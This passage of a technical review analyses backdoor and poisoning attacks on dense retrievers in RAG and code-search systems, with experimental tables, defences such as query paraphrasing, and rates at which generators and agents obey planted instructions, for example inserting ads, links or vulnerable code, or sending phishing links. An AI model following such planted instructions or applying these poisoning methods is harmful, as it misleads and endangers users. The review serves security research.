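| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | 10.33% | 32.92% | 0.25% | 3.94% | 60.93% |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard, poisoned ones removed | 50.10% | 72.69% | 7.19% | 21.95% | 57.97% |
| 127 in-batch, 128 hard | 12.50% | 35.29% | 0.30% | 3.74% | 59.74% |
| 128 hard | 59.94% | 82.73% | 14.47% | 40.85% | 60.24% |

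The backdoor is weak when training uses only in-batch negatives. Replacing half of them with hard negatives triples ASR@5 even though the total number of negatives stays at 127, so the type of negative matters as well as the number. With only hard negatives, ASR@50 reaches 82.73%.

Long and colleagues attribute this to poisoned examples pushing one another away when they serve as in-batch negatives. This doesn't happen in the hard-negatives-only setting, because BM25 retrieved the hard negatives from the clean collection.

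The runs without poisoned negatives support this explanation. In the half-and-half mixture, removing them raised ASR@5 from 10.33% to 50.10%, close to the 59.94% for hard negatives alone. With in-batch negatives alone, removing them raised the rate by only five percentage points. The backdoor therefore also seems to need clean passages that are hard to tell from the right one, which is consistent with the gradient argument.

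One drawback for the attacker is that grammatically correct queries can also return attacker passages. With hard negatives only, 40.85% of correct WebQuestions queries returned one in the top 50. The retriever still found the right passage as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the attack. Safe retrieval accuracy, which also requires that no attacker passage appears, was 48.62% in the top 50, compared with 77.02% for the unpoisoned retriever.

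A likely reason is that, in this setting, passages with added mistakes are sometimes positives but never negatives, so nothing in training discourages the retriever from scoring them highly for every query. The retriever can then learn to favor passages with mistakes even when the query has none. In-batch negatives correct this by using poisoned passages as wrong answers to clean queries. Long and colleagues don't make this argument, but it would explain why the same leak appears when they remove poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives.

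The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between a strong backdoor and a hidden one, and the developer unknowingly settles it by choosing the negatives. Developers still have good reason to use hard negatives. On WebQuestions, the retriever trained without them had a top-five accuracy of 51.13%, against 59.74% for the usual mixture. The results for that mixture are also the best guide to what an outsider could expect, since the 82.73% depends on an unusual way of training.

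### The missing control

Two badly written texts might have similar vectors in any retriever, poisoned or not. Running the queries with mistakes through an unpoisoned retriever and counting how often the planted passages appear would measure this effect. Long and colleagues didn't do this in their main experiments, where they gave the unpoisoned DPR only correct queries. The SQuAD figures of 52.22% and 1.46% come from different queries to the same backdoored retriever, so the gap between them combines the effect of the backdoor with any ordinary similarity between texts with mistakes.

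An appendix to the later version does include the test, but for a different retriever, Contriever, which is first trained on unlabelled text. The team fine-tuned it for just 1,000 steps. These are the rates for queries with mistakes.

| | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned Contriever | 0.38% | 1.56% | 3.45% | 8.86% |
| Backdoored Contriever | 3.19% | 8.86% | 15.90% | 35.54% |

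Poisoning raised the rate by a factor of four to eight, so most of the effect comes from the poisoning. But the unpoisoned rates are still six to eight times what chance would give, if the planted share of the collection was again 0.048%. This is a rough estimate, because the appendix doesn't name the question set or restate the planted share, but it suggests that questions with mistakes tend to retrieve passages with mistakes even without a backdoor.

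If the same factor of about seven applied to DPR, ordinary similarity would account for an ASR@5 of under 2%, which is negligible next to 52.22% but a noticeable share of TREC's 8.79%. It would matter more in longer lists, where it would produce an ASR@50 of about 15%. The retriever trained only with in-batch negatives had an ASR@50 of 14.71%, so the backdoor might account for almost none of that result.

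The experiment on negatives gives separate evidence that ordinary similarity that existed before poisoning can't explain the larger rates. In the half-and-half mixture, changing only the treatment of poisoned negatives in training raised ASR@5 by 40 points, with the same test queries and planted passages.

The backdoor also reduced Contriever's retrieval accuracy more than DPR's. For grammatically correct queries, the share of right passages found in the top five fell from 34.18% to 32.09%, and in the top 100 from 81.49% to 76.93%. The paper describes the clean and backdoored versions as comparable. A developer with a good benchmark could notice the top-100 drop of more than four points, but would have little reason to suspect an attack.

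### Which mistakes and which passages work

To save computation, Long and colleagues ran their smaller tests on WebQuestions with a collection of 210,000 passages, 100 of them planted. The corpus poisoning rate was still 0.048%, but ASR@5 fell from 12.50% to 6.59% and ASR@50 from 35.29% to 15.26%. The 10,000 planted passages in the full collection cover many subjects, so one of them is more likely to overlap with the query in content as well as in its mistakes. The drop is another reason not to read much into the corpus rate.

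In this smaller collection, the team also replaced the 100 Wikipedia passages with film reviews from IMDB, again with added mistakes. The training pairs contained only Wikipedia passages, so the retriever had never trained on text of this kind. ASR@5 rose to 9.10% and ASR@50 to 17.18%. The retriever had evidently learned something about mistakes in general, which an attacker would need in order to plant their own message. It is less clear why the reviews did better than the Wikipedia text. Film reviews are already informal, so their style may have been part of the trigger, and a run with unaltered reviews would have shown whether it was.

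Some kinds of mistake made much better triggers than others. Long and colleagues trained separate retrievers on five kinds:

| Kind of change | ASR@5 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form | 20.37% | 29.28% |
| Synonym in place of the original word | 20.18% | 32.09% |
| Wrong or missing article or determiner | 13.19% | 24.21% |
| Singular for plural, or the reverse | 8.96% | 20.62% |
| Wrong or missing preposition | 2.22% | 7.38% |

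Preposition mistakes barely worked as triggers, perhaps because prepositions have little influence on the vectors. Swapping words for their synonyms did work, although it isn't a grammar mistake. This suggests that the retriever can pick up any consistent oddity of wording that queries and passages share, and that a grammar checker would miss some effective triggers.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the team's advice to use a broad range of mistakes. Assuming that this test also used WebQuestions, verb forms alone gave a higher ASR@5 than the full mixture did in either collection. But in another test, removing rare replacements from the table greatly lowered the success rate. The explanation may be that a single kind of mistake gives the retriever a more consistent signal, while trimming a table of mixed mistakes weakens the signal without making it more consistent. A broad mixture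 still has the advantage that more users will trigger the backdoor by accident.

Adding more mistakes per sentence helped the attack little. The later version also tests mistakes from a second collection, W&I, which it describes as the work of native speakers, and reports a slightly lower success rate. In all these tests, a program added the mistakes. Real users also misspell words, leave out much of the sentence and type keywords in no particular order, so the success rates for their queries could be quite different.

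### Filters and paraphrasing

Long and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could pick out the planted passages. They used it to calculate how predictable each passage was, and compared 210,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages with 100 planted ones. The two groups overlapped, so a filter strict enough to catch the planted passages would also have thrown out many ordinary ones. Ten passages from an earlier attack, which chose words using the retriever's gradients, did stand out clearly on this measure. In the later version, the lengths of the passage vectors didn't separate the planted passages from ordinary ones either.

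This shows only that two simple statistics fail to detect the passages. Neither measures grammar mistakes, so a check that does might still find them. The team left out grammar correction, arguing that a victim wouldn't know the trigger. That reason is weak, since someone might well correct queries or clean up a collection just to improve search results.

In the later version, the team had ChatGPT paraphrase each query before the search. This removed the mistakes that act as the trigger and defeated the attack completely. In the smaller collection, ASR@5 fell from 6.59% to 0.10% and ASR@50 from 15.26% to 1.33%, both slightly below the rates for queries that never had mistakes.

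The paper calls this defence impractical because developers would have to set it up in advance and because a paraphrase might change what the user meant. The second objection is reasonable, and the test results don't include how often the rewritten queries found the right passage. The first is less convincing because paraphrasing works here without any knowledge of the trigger, so a developer who rewrites queries for other reasons would already be protected.

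None of these defences examines the training pairs, where the attack is easiest to detect. At a training poisoning rate of 20%, a random sample of 50 pairs would contain about ten with grammar mistakes in both the question and the passage. A reader might attribute some of the mistakes in the questions to carelessness, but ten Wikipedia passages with such mistakes would be hard to miss.

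## Experiments that tie a whole topic to one planted document

Paraphrasing a query removes its grammar mistakes but keeps its subject. In October 2024, Clop and Teglia, researchers at the technology company Thales, used the subject as the trigger. Their backdoored retrievers ranked one planted document first for at least 97% of queries on the chosen topic. The grammar backdoor stayed far below that rate, even with 10,000 planted passages.

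### One document against a whole collection

In this scenario, the attacker gives the victim a set of training pairs and a collection of documents to search. Some of the pairs are legitimate, and the rest wrongly pair queries on the target topic with one document of instructions for the generator. The victim then fine-tunes GTE-large, an English embedding model, on the pairs, keeping the passage encoder frozen and using a mixture of random and hard negatives.

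Clop and Teglia tested two topics. The planted document for Alzheimer's disease contains an instruction to invite the user to click on a link, and the one for nutrition contains an instruction to advertise a meal delivery service with a coupon code. They ran the tests on NFCorpus, a small medical collection, and HotpotQA, a general collection more than 1,000 times as large. Both collections already hold documents on the two topics, so the planted document has to outrank genuine answers.

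For comparison, the researchers left the retriever unchanged and planted a small set of documents, each containing instructions and a ChatGPT-written passage on the topic. The document used with the backdoor doesn't need such a passage because the poisoned training already ensures that the retriever finds it.

| Topic and collection | ASR@1, planting only | ASR@1, backdoor | ASR@20, planting only | ASR@20, backdoor |
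|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 97% | 46% | 97% |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 98% | 44% | 100% |

In both collections, the backdoor's lead is larger for nutrition, the broader topic. Most questions about Alzheimer's disease contain the word "Alzheimer", so a passage full of that word is fairly close to all of them. Nutrition has no such keyword. A question about salt and one about vitamins have quite different vectors, and a general passage on healthy eating usually ranks below a document about salt or vitamins. The backdoor avoids this problem because training moves both questions' vectors towards the planted document.

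The lead also depends on how many documents the system retrieves. When it retrieves 20, planting alone reaches 99% and 91% for Alzheimer's disease, so an attacker would gain little from poisoning the training data. For nutrition, planting alone still misses more than half of the queries.

When the planted document isn't the first result, it tends to be missing from the top 20 as well. On NFCorpus, the backdoor's success rate for nutrition is 97% whether one counts only the first result or the first 20, so the planted document was outside the top 20 for the other 3% of queries. The retriever probably didn't identify these queries as being about nutrition.

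Clop and Teglia don't report how often an unpoisoned retriever returns the backdoor's document, but the rate is probably close to zero. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted a bare instruction in 11 collections, including these two, and it never reached the top five results. But their retriever was a different GTE model, and their instruction was unrelated to the queries, while the Alzheimer's document at least describes its link as being about the disease.

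### What a developer would notice

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Clop and Teglia measured it on queries outside the target topics.

| Retriever | NFCorpus, first result | NFCorpus, first five | HotpotQA, first result | HotpotQA, first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48% | 33% | 82% | 24% |
| Fine-tuned on clean pairs | 52% | 40% | 82% | 27% |
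| Alzheimer's backdoor | 51% | 40% | 82% | 27% |
| Nutrition backdoor | 52% | 40% | 82% | 27% |

The poisoned dataset improves the retriever almost exactly as much as the clean one. A developer who compared precision before and after fine-tuning would conclude that the dataset was good and keep the fine-tuned retriever.

A leak doesn't always lower precision, though. On NFCorpus, about half of the first results are already irrelevant, and replacing one of those with the planted document doesn't change precision. Safe retrieval accuracy would reveal such a leak, but Clop and Teglia don't report that measure or a similar one. The most useful questions to check would be those close to the topic, such as questions about other kinds of dementia.

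A backdoor this consistent might also be easy to spot in use. A document that ranks first for every question about nutrition will stand out in a count of the most frequently retrieved documents, and anyone who opens it will find instructions to a language model.

### What the victim has to accept

The main objection, which Clop and Teglia raise themselves, is that the backdoor is harder to carry out than planting documents because the victim has to fine-tune on the attacker's dataset. In their version, the victim also has to search the attacker's collection.

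The two conditions are not fully independent, because public retrieval datasets often bundle training queries with the documents that answer them. A developer building a medical search tool might take both from one download. A company that searches its own files is better protected because, even if it trains on the attacker's pairs, the planted document, or something very close to it, would have to get into those files some other way.

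Planting has also improved since 2024. Chang and colleagues put a short string of optimised words in front of the instruction, using only the vectors that an embedding service returns. With five to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), a single planted text reached the top five for nearly every target query on NFCorpus and HotpotQA, for as little as $0.21 per query. Chang and colleagues class Clop and Teglia's experiment among proof-of-concept designs that don't establish whether retrieval would happen under realistic conditions. This criticism is a little harsh, since Clop and Teglia did measure retrieval in large collections, but it is fair about the poisoned fine-tuning.

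The newer attack needs a separate text for each question, and the attacker has to guess the question in advance, though rewording it usually lowers the attack's success rate by less than ten percentage points. Covering 1,000 different questions about nutrition would therefore take about $210 and 1,000 planted documents, whereas the backdoor needs one document. An attacker targeting only a few predictable questions now has little reason to poison a training set.

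It is also unclear how far the retrieval results generalise, since they come from one embedding model and two health topics. Clop and Teglia don't give the number of poisoned pairs or of triggered test queries. They expect similar results from other embedding models, but didn't test any. They describe freezing the passage encoder as standard practice, but the results may not carry over to retrievers that use one encoder for both queries and passages.

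### From the retrieved document to the answer

The planted document has no effect unless a generator follows its instructions. Clop and Teglia tested three small generators: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They counted an attack as successful if the link or coupon code appeared in the answer.

They first tested how readily the generators follow an inserted instruction, placing it at each of the ten possible positions among nine retrieved documents. They also tried six wordings, from a plain request to an urgent demand. The generators followed the instruction less often when it appeared lower in the list. Llama-3 followed it up to 91% of the time, while Vicuna never exceeded 27%.

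The complete systems obeyed more often. Each cell below gives the success rate for the backdoor, followed by the rate for planting only.

| Generator and topic | NFCorpus, 3 documents | NFCorpus, 10 documents | HotpotQA, 3 documents | HotpotQA, 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, Alzheimer's | 100% / 81% | 95% / 95% | 99% / 46% | 100% / 78% |
| Mistral, Alzheimer's | 100% / 81% | 99% / 94% | 99% / 46% | 100% / 78% |
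| Vicuna, Alzheimer's | 75% / 46% | 17% / 19% | 83% / 35% | 62% / 39% |
| Llama-3, nutrition | 96% / 22% | 96% / 37% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 33% |
| Mistral, nutrition | 96% / 19% | 91% / 25% | 98% / 17% | 99% / 33% |
| Vicuna, nutrition | 79% / 18% | 71% / 22% | 90% / 15% | 88% / 33% |

Llama-3 followed almost every planted document it received. When the attack used planting only and the retriever returned five or ten documents, the attack succeeded as often on Llama-3 as on the retriever, to the nearest percentage point, for both topics and both collections. Many of the planted documents ranked well below first, so the effect of position had nearly disappeared.

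Clop and Teglia say this happened because the instructions now suited the questions. An advertisement for healthy meals fits an answer about nutrition better than an answer about a random subject. They add that a grammar trigger would lose this advantage, because the attacker can't know what the question will be about. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by swapping the two instructions. In the planting-only runs, the generator may also have received the same instruction from several documents at once.

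Vicuna's results on Alzheimer's disease show how other documents can weaken an instruction's effect. On NFCorpus, the backdoored retriever always ranked the planted document first, yet success fell from 75% with three documents to 35% with five and 17% with ten. Planting the document without the backdoor succeeded 32% of the time with five documents and 19% with ten, so the backdoor helped only slightly with five and not at all with ten.

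The amount of text seems to matter more than the number of documents. According to Chang and colleagues, the average document has 232 words in NFCorpus and 46 in HotpotQA. Ten NFCorpus results therefore contain about 2,100 words of genuine text besides the planted document, while 20 HotpotQA results contain about 900. Vicuna's success rate with those 20 HotpotQA results was 46%. Clop and Teglia also noticed that shorter or fewer documents seemed to help the attack. But Vicuna's results for nutrition barely change with the number of documents, so length can't be the only factor.

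### Whether newer generators still obey

Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, so their results are a poor guide to current models. Results from later studies are very mixed, partly because each team planted a different kind of instruction.

Chang and colleagues ran the closest later test, planting an instruction to answer "Yes" to every question. Averaged over their 11 collections, the attack succeeded about 51% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 69% with the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. With the newer Qwen3 models, it succeeded 69% to 83% of the time, depending on the model's size, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, was hardly safer than the others.

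Chang and colleagues' attack succeeded about 75% of the time with Qwen3-4B, but *SearchInject* (2026) confirmed no successes with that model or with Phi-4-mini. All 104 of its planted instructions reached the top five results, yet neither model was confirmed to have carried one out. Four cases remained unresolved for each model and prompt. The results probably differ because some of the instructions in *SearchInject* asked for a cipher or another exact output. In five responses that at first looked like successes, the requested cipher was missing, so the models may have tried to obey and failed.

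Results for one model can differ just as much between tasks. When Chang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o access to a mailbox containing one malicious email, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer in at most 16% of runs but sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in at least 92%.

Most tests of recent commercial models involve agents, which run commands or use other software, and the planted instructions ask for serious harm such as stealing passwords. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models this way and found an average success rate of 19.6%. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, often because it treated the planted instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. The rate was 12.6% for GPT-5.4 but 41.9% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so newer models aren't reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut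 its runs short.

In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates between 0.5% and 8.5% across the models. A model's family and training affected the rate more than its general ability did. These attackers also had to hide what they had done, which Clop and Teglia don't try to do with their document.

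The best models now resist most attacks written in advance. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a set of attacks from such competitions, run by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

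Attackers succeed far more often when they can practise. In Gray Swan's set, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker that had trained on the same coding tasks used in the test succeeded in about 91% of its attempts against Opus 5 without extra safeguards. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, but someone who plants a document through a backdoored retriever can first test different wordings on a public model and needs only one that works.

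None of these tests involves telling a leading 2026 model to add a link or a coupon code to an otherwise normal answer. A model may have less reason to treat that as an attack than a request to steal passwords, so the low rates for agents could understate the risk. Developers can reduce this risk by warning the model about planted instructions. Such a warning cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in a set of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because they usually worked.

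## Experiments on code search and code generation

Programmers often search for code by describing what it should do. Neural code search handles these queries with dense retrieval, using functions as the passages. Researchers planted backdoors in neural code search models in 2022, more than a year before Long and colleagues attacked a retriever for ordinary text. The first attacks moved chosen code up the ranking but rarely to the top. A stronger attack from December 2025 gets vulnerable code into the top five results for 37% to 51% of the queries it targets.

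### Why code came first

Programmers often write a short description of what a function does, and dataset builders turn the two into a training pair, with the description as the query and the function as the positive. CodeSearchNet, the dataset behind most of this research, contains 2,326,976 such pairs from GitHub. Anyone who publishes a repository there writes both the descriptions and the functions, so an attacker could supply poisoned pairs without access to the training process.

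Code is also easy to mark with a trigger, because renaming a variable or adding a line that never runs does not change what the program does. Swapping words in a paragraph of ordinary text tends to change its meaning or make it read oddly.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *You See What I Want You to See*, inserted a few lines of logging code into every Python function in the training data whose description contained the word "file", about 6% of the data. The inserted lines never run, so each function still does what its description says and the pairs are clean-label. Code-search papers call the query word the "target" and the inserted code the "trigger". For retrievers, "trigger" usually means whatever activates the backdoor, which here is the word "file", so the inserted code is better called a marker.

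The marker is harmless on its own, but once the retriever associates it with "file", the attacker adds it to a function that has a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for code that removes a file without raising an error if the file is missing. The attack moved a vulnerable function from ninth place to first. The function passes the file name to the operating system's command shell, where a malicious name could run other commands.

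### Higher in the list, but rarely at the top

Wan and colleagues measured the effect by adding the marker to the middle-ranked function for each "file" query and recording the function's new rank. They also measured ordinary search quality by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the right function, averaged over queries, so a perfect retriever scores 1.

| Model | ASR@5 | Average position of the marked function, before and after poisoning | MRR, before and after poisoning |
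|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, an older type of network | 72.96% | top 50%, top 4% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| Small Transformer | 5.21% | top 49%, top 8% | 0.58, 0.58 |
| CodeBERT, pre-trained on code and text | 0% | top 44%, top 29% | 0.93, 0.92 |

The attack worked well only on the model that was worst at search. Even on that model, ASR@5 fell from 73% to 11% when the researchers marked three quarters of the "file" functions instead of all of them.

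The marker lowered the rank of functions for queries without "file". On the BiRNN model, their average position fell from the top 48% to the top 83%, probably because marked functions often serve as negatives for such queries during training, as poisoned passages did in the grammar experiments.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, replaced the logging code with a short addition to a function or variable name. Their attack, BadCode, adds a fragment that is already common in code described with the trigger word and rare in other code, which makes the association easier to learn. The addition is also harder to notice than logging code. Students who had learned about backdoors in text found all the functions with logging code but only 40% of those with altered names.

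With one fixed marker per trigger word, BadCode moved marked functions from the middle of the ranking to the top 11%, on average across three words and two models. Only 1.58% of the marked functions reached the top five.

This low rate is partly due to the test, since a function from the middle of the list usually has little to do with the query. When Sun and colleagues started with the function in 11th place, 40.06% reached the top five and 78.75% reached the top ten. The top-ten result is less impressive because the function had to move up only one place, and they achieved 64.90% with the older logging attack.

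A person searching for code can scroll past the first results, compare several functions and reject one that looks wrong. A generator usually receives only the few functions that the retriever ranks highest, because prompts have limited space and very long ones can make its answers worse. If the prompt includes the top ten functions, for example, moving a flawed function from 11th place to tenth puts it in the prompt, while moving it from 500th to 110th has no effect on the generator.

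### Why matching pairs teach the association weakly

The retriever can match a clean-label pair largely without the marker. If a description and its function both mention strings and numbers, for example, those words alone can be enough. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the weak results to this overlap. That explanation is consistent with the loss formula, which gives little weight to pairs the retriever already matches well.

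Qi and colleagues paired each query with a function that had very little similarity to it, then added a trigger word to the query and a marker to the function. The trigger and marker became the main clue that the two belonged together.

The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data for two small models in two programming languages. ASR@5 was at most 0.16% with matching pairs and between 92.90% and 99.96% with mismatched pairs. MRR fell by less than 0.01 compared with an unpoisoned model. The mismatched pairs also covered a more varied set of queries, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

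This is strong experimental support for the argument that a mismatched pair has much more influence than a clean-label one. It also shows that a mismatched attack doesn't have to tie the trigger to a single passage. The functions in the poisoned pairs shared only the marker, so the backdoor worked on other functions the attacker marked later.

Qi and colleagues tested mismatched pairs alone on only the two small models. To reach an ASR@5 of about 98% on CodeBERT, they also changed the training procedure to directly reward high scores for marked functions, which an outsider who supplies only training pairs can't do.

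Because the association depends on a particular query word, a defender can try to break it by changing that word. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces common words in a query with rarer synonyms or a blank and checks how much the ranking changes. It beat three earlier detectors, but only about 19% of the queries it flagged contained the real trigger. Synonyms also reorder the results of a clean retriever. In a preliminary test, functions moved an average of 100.8 places with a poisoned model and 86.9 with a clean one.

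### Ten vulnerable functions among 22,000

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, attacked systems that generate code with the help of retrieved examples. Their method, VenomRACG, keeps each description paired with its own function but weakens the match by replacing a variable name with the marker. It chooses the name whose replacement changes the function's vector most. The retriever then has fewer ordinary clues and should rely more on the marker. The weaker match should also give the pair more weight in training.

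The marker's placement made a large difference. With "file" as the trigger, ASR@5 was 50.04%, compared with 16.49% when the marker replaced a variable name with a similar meaning.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the Python part of CodeSearchNet, using "given", "file" and "get" as triggers in separate tests. For each trigger, they added a marker to every training function whose description contained the word (about 6% to 8% of the data). They then added the marker to ten real vulnerable functions and placed them in a collection of 22,176. The "0.05%" in their abstract is therefore the poisoned share of the search collection, not of the training data.

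In the first version of the attack, the attacker knows what the collection contains and plants vulnerable functions that resemble its typical contents. In the second, the attacker has to use other public datasets as a guide.

| Trigger | ASR@5, collection known | ASR@5, collection unknown | ASR@10, collection known | ASR@10, collection unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "given" | 36.64% | 51.29% | 51.23% | 66.06% |
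| "file" | 50.04% | 39.41% | 63.70% | 55.82% |
| "get" | 38.58% | 42.13% | 51.18% | 53.54% |

In their introduction, Li and colleagues attribute the headline ASR@5 of 51.29% to an attacker who knows the collection, but in their detailed results that figure is for the attacker who doesn't. The highest rate with that knowledge is 50.04%. Knowing the collection helped with "file" but not with the other two words. Planting randomly chosen vulnerable functions still gave an ASR@5 of 38.50% for "file", so the poisoned training seems to matter more than which functions the attacker plants.

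BadCode did far worse in the same tests. Its ASR@5 ranged from 0.23% to 2.30% and averaged about 0.8%. The 0.23% for "given" is the rate expected by chance with ten planted functions in a collection of this size.

On queries without the trigger, the backdoored retrievers had an MRR between 0.657 and 0.669, higher than the clean retriever's 0.614. Li and colleagues suggest the attack may sharpen the boundary between targeted and other queries. A simpler explanation is that the clean retriever's score was unusually low, since most retrievers with the older backdoors also scored higher.

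The paper does not report how often triggered queries still found the right function. The right functions in the collection have no marker, so training may have lowered their ranking for these queries. A developer who tested the retriever on questions about files might notice such a drop. Three existing automated detection methods did not reliably identify the planted functions.

### What the generators wrote

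Li and colleagues gave the top ten functions to two generators, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and used DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether the resulting code was vulnerable. Without an attack, 17.56% of GPT-4o's answers were vulnerable. With "given" as the trigger and the collection unknown, the share was 41.44%. This was the only one of the six combinations in the table where GPT-4o's rate exceeded 40%, and the lowest rate was 29.49%.

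The comparison with 17.56% probably exaggerates the effect of the planted code. With BadCode and the trigger "get", 26.37% of GPT-4o's answers were vulnerable when the attacker knew the collection, but a planted function reached the top ten for fewer than 1% of the queries, so something else must explain most of the increase. Requests containing "get" may lead to more code that the judge considers vulnerable. GPT-4o's rate of vulnerable answers was 5 to 21 percentage points higher with VenomRACG than with BadCode.

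The judge also made many mistakes. On 100 pieces of code that two programmers had reviewed, it caught 71.2% of the vulnerable ones but wrongly flagged 22.9% of the safe ones. This false-alarm rate is higher than the 17.56% measured without an attack, so much of that baseline could be false alarms. The differences between attacks are more informative than the absolute rates.

An attacker who can plant code may not need a backdoor. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the retriever unchanged. When the attacker knew a request in advance, planting a single function was enough to make about 48% of the answers from CodeLlama, another generator, vulnerable. When the attacker didn't know the requests, they had to plant vulnerable code equal to 20% of the collection to make about 36% of the answers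 vulnerable. That is about 2,400 functions for a collection of 12,053, while VenomRACG used ten.

The two studies used different collections and generators, so this comparison is rough. But the backdoor, like Clop and Teglia's, works on requests the attacker can't predict. Newer attacks without a backdoor still depend on specific requests. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) plants 85 functions, each with its own matching query, and *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) edits a function so it ranks highly for one given query.

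### From code to ordinary text

Li et al. assume that the attacker trains the retriever and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face, where developers download models. Wan et al. and Sun et al. instead assume that the attacker controls only part of the training data.

VenomRACG uses the standard contrastive loss and changes only the training pairs, so an outsider who could make the same changes should produce much the same backdoor. But the attack requires altering every function whose description contains a common word. Someone who trains and publishes the model can do this, but contributing a few repositories doesn't give an outsider control over enough of the training pairs.

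Developers often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which complicates attacks that spread a backdoor through a published model. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!* presents an attack on code encoders that leaves users with a backdoored model even when their own training data is clean.

The advantage of mismatched pairs should carry over to ordinary text, because it comes from the loss. Common query words can also serve as triggers in any search engine. The markers are harder to transfer, because an odd word repeated across unrelated encyclopedia passages stands out in a way that an odd variable name in a program does not. The nearest equivalent in text is probably Long and colleagues' synonym swaps.

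The length of the planted text may also matter, since a marker makes up a larger share of a short function than of a long document. When Li and colleagues planted the ten shortest vulnerable functions, ASR@5 for "file" was 43.89%, compared with 38.50% for ten chosen at random. This modest difference suggests that longer passages would weaken the marker's effect.

VenomRACG also had the advantage of a retriever trained and tested on the same dataset. A general text retriever is trained on data from many sources, most of them outside the attacker's control. For any common word, that data includes many clean pairs whose queries contain it. Wan and colleagues' results suggest that these clean pairs could weaken the backdoor considerably.

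## Experiments with agents that search repeatedly

A basic RAG system searches once for each question, using the user's words. A search agent is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. A backdoored retriever can therefore mislead an agent several times in one task. But the trigger is in the user's question, and the agent may leave it out of its queries.

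Suppose a user asks where the author of *Empire of the Sun* grew up. The agent might first search for the novel's author and then for J. G. Ballard's childhood. If "author" is the trigger, only the first query contains it. But if the first search returns nothing about the novel, the agent may never get Ballard's name, which it needs for the second search.

Search logs suggest that earlier results often shape later queries. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, analysed 14.44 million requests that automated clients sent to a research search service. On average, 54% of the new words in a client's next query had appeared in passages returned earlier in the same session. This doesn't prove that the clients took the words from those passages, since a question and its sources share vocabulary anyway.

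Searching repeatedly can also protect an agent. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages and was designed for systems that search once. Against agents, it produced the attacker's chosen answer in at most 10% of runs, even though the researchers had tailored the passages to the agents' own queries. The attack still reduced one agent's share of correct answers on HotpotQA from 68% to 44%, so it seems much easier to make an agent answer wrongly than to control which answer it gives.

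### A backdoored retriever and an unchanged collection

In September 2026, Xu and colleagues tested three ways for a backdoored retriever to harm an agent: hiding useful evidence, repeatedly returning one existing document, and prolonging the search. None of them requires the agent to give a particular answer. The attacker publishes the finished retriever and adds no text to the victim's collection, so a filter that looks for malicious passages would find nothing.

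The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For the first two attacks, the researchers backdoored two open retrievers, E5 and Contriever. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions usually require facts from more than one page.

The system follows the design in *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which adds the user's original question to every query the agent writes. This helps the attacker because a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every search.

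Little other research can be compared with these results. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such agents and found none about attackers who control part of the supply chain, such as the search service. The review excluded backdoors in model weights.

### Hiding useful evidence

Xu and colleagues tried to hide useful evidence by training the retriever to return irrelevant passages for triggered questions. They paired each triggered input with a passage that the original retriever had scored among the least relevant, after excluding any that supported the answer. Unlike Clop and Teglia's, these mismatched pairs don't all lead to one document. The retriever may learn to ignore what a triggered question is about.

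The researchers trained a separate retriever for each of three triggers: "author", "how" and the symbol "##". The table gives F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match the reference answer.

| Questions and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, "author" | Backdoored, "how" | Backdoored, "##" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 to 55.9 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
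| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 to 52.9 | 26.6 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 71.2 to 72.4 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
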